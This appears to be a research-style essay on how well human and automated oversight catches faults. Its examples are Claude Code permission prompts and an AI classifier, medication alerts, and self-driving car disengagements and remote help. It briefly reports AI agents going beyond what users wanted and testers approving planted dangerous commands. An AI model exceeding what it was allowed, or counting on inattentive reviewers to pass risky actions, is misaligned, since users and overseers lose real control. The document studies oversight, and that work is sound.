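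| Fault rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Faults per 10,000 proposals | Faults that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 42% | 5,000 | 178 |
| 10% | 76% | 10% | 1,000 | 240 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.6% | 100 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 |

When the fault rate falls from 50% to 10%, the number of faulty proposals that go ahead rises from 178 to 240. The firm is still much better off, because the reviewer no longer discards 42% of the sound proposals. But anyone who counted only the accidents would think the new optimizer was more dangerous.

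At a fault rate of 0.1%, the reviewer catches one fault for every 20,000 proposals read. If a fault costs 50, almost no one should pay for that review. If a fault costs 5,000, the ideal reviewer catches 74% of faults instead of 5%, but must also reject about 9% of sound proposals, which is roughly 120 unnecessary overrides for every fault caught. Few people are likely to keep this up, particularly if colleagues complain about each override.

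A low catch rate therefore does not prove negligence. But real reviewers probably do worse than the table suggests, because of complacency and because designers tend to fix the most obvious faults first, leaving the ones that look less suspicious.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

AI coding agents are a good place to look for this pattern because they ask for permission often and are usually right. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate may have risen because the agent improved, because users became less careful, or both.

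Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how many dangerous commands people would notice. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

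Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The company's AI classifier, which automatically reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Six commands are limited evidence, but people seem to be a poor backup for software if they tend to miss the same things.

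Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of them early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Complacency and the low-prevalence effect would both produce this decline, since each harmless prompt makes danger seem rarer. Tiredness would too, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands more readily from the start.

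Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command deleted something. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. A programmer protecting their own work might well refuse more than 14% of dangerous commands, but reaching 89% would take a very large difference.

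The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 of them but would have been useless. Anthropic does not report a false override rate from this experiment for either the testers or the check.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

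The automated check may also do worse when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. Anthropic wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because most people in it were evidently not reviewing carefully.

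### When approval is deserved

Most of the approvals behind the 97% were probably correct, because most commands are routine. Likewise, staff at a public agency who almost never override a risk score may be right to accept it. To show that they are rubber-stamping, a critic would need to check a sample of accepted scores against what happened later.

Officials in several field studies were less deferential than Skitka's students. Lee and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Imai and others in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, judges used risk scores less over time. At Georgia State University, Schechtman and others estimated that advisers had plausibly based about two-thirds of their interventions on information the algorithm lacked. These people were making decisions they had been trained to make, often about someone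 they could ask questions, whereas a programmer who has already approved dozens of commands that afternoon has little reason to think about the next one.

An algorithm can also influence reviewers who don't follow its advice. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. This shift could undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions became more accurate. If reviewers gradually adopt the optimizer's objective, they will stop seeing its misaligned proposals as faulty, however carefully they read them.

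### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often. The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which suggests that fewer prompts would help, but even fresh testers approved about five in six.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. Each plan combines many choices, so this rate doesn't show that users scrutinize larger decisions more closely. If a plan contained 16 choices and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans without paying any extra attention. To test whether people read plans more carefully, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users notice it.

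Software can also screen out harmless proposals first, so the few that reach a person are more likely to be faulty. In the ideal-reviewer table, raising the share of faulty proposals from 1% to 10% raises the catch rate from 31% to 76%. But the reviewer never sees the faulty proposals that the software wrongly screens out as harmless.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests giving reviewers no other task while they review. This is practical for a large payment or a change to a production database, but not for every command an agent runs.

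### Accountability

Organisations often try to improve review by making someone answerable for it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, using airline-style flight scenarios. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more conscientious.

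Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked a proposal may therefore be wrong, and a signature is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

Accountability can also discourage overrides, because approving is safer for staff who have to justify each override but not each approval. This effect isn't inevitable, since the child-welfare workers who needed a supervisor's permission to override a score still overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones.

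Watching people directly may work better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which video-recording searchers improved their detection overall, though they still missed targets more often when they were rare.

### Planted tests

Airport security in many countries plants fake threats to keep screeners alert. Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. Planted tests also measure the catch rate, which helps estimate how many real faults there are.

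Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T made students better at finding the real Ts without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at items that resembled the target planted most often, but didn't inspect more items.

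The main weakness of planted tests is that a firm that plants only familiar faults can't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing unfamiliar ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os.

Planted tests also take up reviewers' attention. The later experiment used about one planted display for every three real ones. If one proposal in 1,000 were faulty and detection improved by the same amount, reviewers would catch one more fault in every 13,000 real proposals, but they would also have to read about 4,400 planted ones.

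Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several that didn't remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

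The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But with these instructions people pick an item every time, even though there is usually no target. When they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned.

A second reviewer may help, but experiments disagree on whether adding one reduces the low-prevalence effect, and it roughly doubles the work of review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

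These results are a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, calls for overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on an AI system's output. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Requiring organisations to plant faults and report how many their reviewers caught would at least show whether the oversight was working.

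## Medication alerts: override rates of 50 to 90 percent

Medication alerts reverse the usual roles, because the human proposes an action and the software checks it. When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results. If it detects a possible problem, it shows a warning, and the clinician cancels the order, changes it or overrides the warning.

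*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the medication alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. Warnings popped up when a clinician tried to sign a batch of orders, and the clinician had to click "Override" or "Erase Order" to continue. An order for warfarin, a blood thinner, could trigger several warnings at once if the patient was already taking warfarin, was allergic to it and was taking a drug that interacted with it. The warnings all appeared in one window, in the same font and colour.

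The alert is the proposal, and if the clinician overrides it, their own order goes through. The patient then gets the same treatment as without the software, a few seconds later. A needless alert is a faulty proposal, and the clinician is right to override it. The software is only loosely an optimizer, because it looks up known risks in a database and doesn't search for the best treatment.

### When 95 overrides in 100 are correct

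Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts concern an order that the clinician should change. The table compares three clinicians who each see 100 alerts.

| Clinician | Override rate | Dangerous orders changed | Safe orders changed | Share of overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 95% | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Accepts five alerts at random | 95% | 0.25 | 4.75 | 95% |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95% |

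The first two clinicians have the same override rate, but the first stops 20 times as many dangerous orders. Even the third clinician, who doesn't need to read the alerts, makes the correct decision 95% of the time.

Some real alerts are about this unselective. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked the medical records for 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall.

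The break-even override rate for such a system can be very high because an override takes only a click. If each alert takes 10 seconds to read, 100 alerts take about 17 minutes. The clinician who judges perfectly changes five dangerous orders in that time, which is about 3.3 minutes of reading for each.

### What clinicians override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In one, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 82,889 (52.6%) of 157,483 outpatient alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate.

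Both figures varied by type of alert. The last column of this table is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the researchers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug not on the approved list | 85% | 57% | 37 |
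| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the kidney alerts had about 11 times as many inappropriate overrides. A hospital that used override rates to decide which alerts to switch off would treat the two alike. It would also keep the duplicate-drug alerts and consider switching off the approved-list alerts first, but neither choice would be based on how useful the alerts are.

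Researchers have studied drug interaction alerts the most. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found override rates from 55% to 98% in 34 studies. In the largest study, clinicians at ten American sites overrode 91% of more than three million alerts. Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. Two of the studies appear to cover the same 24,849 alerts in Massachusetts, but one reports an override rate of 60% and the other 55%.

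O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) report a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. The interval describes uncertainty in the average, so an individual hospital's rate can easily fall outside it.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines what 22 earlier systematic reviews measured. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how often the overrides were appropriate.

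### How researchers judge an override

Pharmacists, doctors or nurses usually make these judgments by reading the patient's record. They apply criteria their team has drawn up for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. For example, they may accept an override of a dose warning if the patient has already tolerated that dose or the clinician plans to adjust the dose.

Assessors within a study agree closely on whether overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues report kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the share of overrides of drug interaction alerts judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95% across studies.

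The 0% figure comes from an intensive care study by Rehr and colleagues, for which Villa Zapata and colleagues list only 15 overridden interaction alerts. Small samples can't explain all of the variation, though. Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, while Slight and colleagues judged 68% appropriate, even though both studied alerts from the same three years with the same 60% override rate. Different criteria or different samples of overrides seem more likely to explain this gap than a difference in the doctors' skill. Close agreement between assessors shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

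Patient outcomes are a useful check on these judgments. In a study that Villa Zapata and colleagues cite, adverse drug events (harm from a medicine) followed 9.4% of the overrides judged inappropriate and 4.3% of those judged appropriate. The assessors had therefore identified riskier decisions, although more than 90% of the overrides they criticised led to no such harm.

These counts also miss alerts that help even though the clinician overrides them. One of the most common reasons clinicians give for an override is that they will monitor the patient. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood test, it has improved the patient's care even though the record shows an override. But clicking "will monitor" is also an easy way to dismiss a warning, so the reason alone doesn't show that any monitoring took place.

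### Volume, repetition and workload

Clinicians who receive many irrelevant alerts may start to dismiss important ones too, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations. People may be overloaded, with too much information to pick out what matters, or desensitized, responding less and less to an alert they have seen before.

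Researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

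An extra reminder could therefore reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 60 in 100 visits. With a fourth reminder per visit, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept only 56.

This calculation assumes that extra reminders cause the fall. But patients with complicated illnesses generate more reminders, and doctors may have good reasons to postpone routine care for them. Repeated overrides are also hard to interpret. If a clinician overrode a drug alert once, the chance of overriding it again for the same patient was 99.9%. Fatigue could explain this, but a sound reason for overriding the first alert would often still apply to the second.

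The results for drug alerts were weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for acceptance to fall further. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, even after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

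The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference. Zara's managers, by contrast, overrode more recommendations when they had more prices to set. Annual totals may not capture the effect of a rushed afternoon, and hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* mentioned time pressure. They also complained that alerts came at bad times. One clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status.

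The New York records showed little sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have had the vaccine. But six reminders are too few to settle the question. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

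### Measuring alert fatigue

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should make people dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians were particularly bad at judging interaction alerts but overrode some other types more often. They may have underestimated the dangers of interactions, in which case explaining the risk more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts.

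Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. This is better than counting overrides because clinicians can respond less appropriately while their override rate hardly changes. The proposal still needs testing.

The measure could miss serious fatigue if it combined all responses. Suppose 5 of 100 alerts matter, and a clinician at first accepts 4 of those and overrides everything else. Later the clinician overrides all 100. The override rate rises from 96% to 100%, and the rate of appropriate responses falls only from 99% to 95%. But the share of important alerts that the clinician acts on falls from 80% to zero. Hospitals would need to track important alerts separately to detect that decline.

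Comparing override rates with a baseline also can't reveal a problem that already existed when the baseline was measured. In the hospital interviews, one clinician reported no fatigue and explained that the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

### Removing and redesigning alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The share of alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, so they still overrode more than nine in ten.

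The hospital's figures for orders with only one alert, which show exactly what the clinician was responding to, make the improvement look doubtful.

| Interaction alerts shown alone | Five months before | Five months after |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but clinicians cancelled fewer than half as many orders. The change was worthwhile if the 223 lost cancellations would have done patients little good. Removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same result if clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that they became more attentive.

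If fatigue had been the main problem, clinicians should also have paid more attention to other alerts. But acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Ancker and colleagues cite another hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts, but the Bayview study cites two others where acceptance didn't change.

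Another approach is tiering, which displays alerts differently according to risk, for example by interrupting the clinician only for the most dangerous orders. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed tiering and several other designs, including shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override. Only tailoring alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to increase prescribers' acceptance of them.

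Hospitals can force clinicians to comply with alerts, but this can delay treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes a randomized trial of a very hard-to-override alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The alert improved prescribing, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others had their warfarin stopped inadvertently. The researchers ended the trial early, although the review reports no harmful outcomes from these problems.

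More selective alerts worked better in a trial by Bakker and colleagues from the same review. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to showing alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the result combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

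Alerts can also use more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for people whose genes make them break the drugs down more slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the annual rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had used these painkillers before. Clinicians may have reasoned that these patients had already tolerated the drugs, which a genetic test can't show.

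### Effects on patients

If clinicians override nine of every ten alerts, the system's value depends on how the tenth affects patients. The review of 69 studies is encouraging overall. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, and seven of the roughly ten studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

Most of these studies had weak designs. Only 13 were randomized trials, and only 12 of the other 56 accounted for seasonal changes, which matter when researchers compare a hospital before and after it introduces alerts. Results also varied among studies that isolated one type of alert: prescribing improved in nine of eleven studies of alerts based on laboratory results, but in only five of ten studies of interaction alerts.

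The evidence that drug interaction alerts protect patients is poor. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies covering 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would change their prescribing. The odds of harm from the targeted interactions were 14% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase, so the studies neither establish a worthwhile benefit nor rule one out. Deaths were too rare to show whether alerts affected them.

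*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced them without alerts. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from before and after the change. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or about 1 in 186, had harmed a patient. The alerts did not significantly change the rates of harm or clinically relevant interactions.

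Alerts can be worthwhile even when harm is rare. If each potential interaction triggered an alert that took 10 seconds to read, clinicians would spend 31 minutes reading for every case of harm. That time would be well spent if it prevented the harm. But these alerts weren't shown to prevent any, and a lower override rate wouldn't have helped if clinicians had only cancelled more harmless orders.

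So a system can be worth having even if clinicians override 90% of its alerts, provided the other 10% catch enough dangerous orders they would otherwise have let through. Standard interaction alerts haven't done this, but the Dutch trial suggests that a more selective set can.

Hospitals may keep alerts that are ineffective. Baysari said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that her team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts were a safety net. She thinks adding more alerts shifts responsibility from the hospital to the clinician, who gets blamed for overriding the one that mattered.

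## Disengagements and remote help in self-driving cars

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report their disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a car with no driver, the term covered any deactivation that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required.

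The car's own technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger could start a disengagement, so the count of disengagements mixed human overrides with cases where the optimizer stopped by itself. Drivers didn't have to report switching to manual control just to park at the end of a shift.

Companies filed a report every year. For each disengagement, they gave who started it, the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and the cause in plain language, such as bad weather or roadworks. They also listed each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

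The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. The rates mentioned at the start are miles divided by disengagements, calculated from Consumer Watchdog's totals for three of those companies.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
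| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its long-run average could plausibly be from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, but even the low end is twice Waymo's average.

### Why the figures don't rank safety

Nuro drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog takes this as evidence that the technology isn't ready for the robotaxi service Nuro is planning with Uber. That could be right, but moving tests from quiet suburbs to busy city streets could also lower the figure, even if the software had improved.

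The number of disengagements depends as much on the driver as on the road. Suppose two companies each test an identical car for a million miles, and each car makes 20 dangerous mistakes.

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes the driver corrects | 20 | 10 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 80 | 0 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous mistakes left uncorrected | 0 | 10 |

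The company with the relaxed driver looks ten times better on disengagements but is much more likely to have a crash. Its figure would improve further if the driver never watched the road.

Each company also decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, claimed one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, but a company with a broader definition might have reported more from the same drives.

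Nearly half of the 9 million test miles had no test driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A mistake is less likely to produce a disengagement when nobody is at the wheel, so a company can raise its miles per disengagement by testing without drivers.

The biggest gap in the official figures was commercial service, which was exempt from reporting. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week across the United States, more than its California test cars had driven in the whole reporting year. The figures therefore left out most of the driving that affected the public.

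### What California collects now

On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that replaced disengagement reports (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must send instead.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
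|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, if the car needs no such person |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. An immobilisation is a stop in a live traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Braking counts as hard if it cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Monthly reporting began in late August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September.

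The companies wanted to end disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, they argued that the count had no clear connection to safety and that expanding it would overwhelm the department with reports of routine deactivations. The department agreed. The new rules also cover commercial service, which is a clear improvement because the department previously learned about robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and the news.

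The old reports were also worth keeping because they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public (Claims Journal, 2020). California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would instead have ended the exemption by requiring companies to report disengagements in commercial service too.

The new reports may also miss some of the most useful overrides. Suppose a car with nothing broken misjudges where a cyclist is heading, and the test driver takes over in time. The old rule counted this as a disengagement. The new one counts a takeover only if it responds to a system failure, and a car working as designed may not have had one. The event would appear in the braking data if the car braked hard enough on a fast enough road, but otherwise it could go unreported. Regulators could avoid this by reading "system failure" broadly, since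 the definition includes degraded performance.

So the new data should be better at showing how often these cars get in other people's way, but worse at showing how often a person had to correct one. Outsiders can't use the data to calculate an override rate.

### Taking over and answering a question

A test driver watches the road and can override the car at any moment. Remote staff at a robotaxi company usually wait until a car signals that it needs help, for instance because something is blocking its lane, and then give it information or suggest a route. Under California's rules, they are called remote assistants. A remote driver, by contrast, steers or brakes the car in real time from somewhere else.

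The vehicle can also reject remote advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it. Counting every remote session as an override would therefore be a mistake, because in most of them nobody overrules a decision the vehicle has made.

Some companies' remote staff can move a car as well as give it advice. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

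A car that can reject a remote assistant's advice can still follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, much like a robot in the off-switch game that defers to a fallible human.

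A car must also detect that it needs help. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November 2026, California barred the company from the state's freeways after more such incidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the state's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard", and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every city. More remote staff wouldn't help a car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one, because it wouldn't request help.

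### How often the cars ask

Nobody outside the companies knows how often robotaxis need remote help. Markey asked seven companies, and all refused to say. He argues in his report that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Phil Koopman argues for a better test, which is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's letter to Markey, published alongside Interiano's, offers some evidence on this. Over the first 127 million miles without a driver, the company counted 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Those miles include any remote help the cars received, so the figure reflects the combined safety of car and assistant.

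Frequency still matters for cost and for what happens when nobody is free to answer. The best public figures are about staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one for every 43 vehicles, though some would have been parked or charging. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by June, but Waymo hasn't published a newer staffing figure.

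These numbers set an upper limit on how much help the cars could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drove four million miles in that time, or about 340 miles per staff hour. That allows at most 11 seconds of human attention per mile. The real amount must be lower, because assistants spend some of their time waiting, and some also deal with crashes and the police.

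Waymo withheld the number of requests because it says the figure would be misleading. Its cars often request help before it is clear they need it, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. This is a fair objection to publishing the raw count, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo didn't give that figure either.

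Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits over a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and Cruise told CNBC it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times reported that staff assisted the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors closed the robotaxi service, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

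### How many cars can one person help?

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can look after the fan-out. A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a car runs for 30 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 1 minute, the fan-out, or the number of cars one person can handle, is 30/1 + 1 = 31. The person helps one car while the other 30 keep driving, and by the time the person has helped all of those, the first needs help again. If a car runs for only 5 minutes between interventions, the fan-out is 5/1 + 1 = 6.

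A fleet of self-driving cars that each need help every five minutes would still need only a sixth as many people as a fleet of taxis with drivers. As with code autocompletion, frequent interventions are practical when each one is short.

By Cruise's figures, its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, for which the formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per assistant. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

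It had good reason to leave some slack, because the formula assumes that cars take turns. Real requests bunch together. Suppose cars run for 30 minutes on average and need 1 minute of help on average, but both times vary randomly (following exponential distributions, the standard assumption in queueing theory). This is how long a car would wait for one assistant to become free:

| Cars per assistant | Share of the time the assistant is busy | Average wait for help |
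|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| 31 | 89% | 4 minutes |

A four-minute wait might be acceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a taxi blocking a junction. Waymo reduces the wait by pooling its assistants, so that any free assistant with the right training can help a car, and by designing its cars to keep working on the problem in the meantime.

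Pooling doesn't help if every car has the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. With 70 assistants on duty, that would be about 23 stops each, on top of requests from every other city. According to the State Assembly's paper, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, so they need enough staff for bad days as well as average ones.

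A company that sets its staffing by the average request rate will therefore have too few people when it needs them most. Waymo's software update after the blackout makes that failure less likely, but something else may cause the next fleet-wide failure.

### When takeovers become rare

A test driver has to watch the road constantly, so the unattended time in the formula is zero and the fan-out is 1, however rarely the car makes a mistake. At 25 mph, Zoox's cars would run for about 2,400 hours between disengagements, so a full-time test driver could go more than a year without one.

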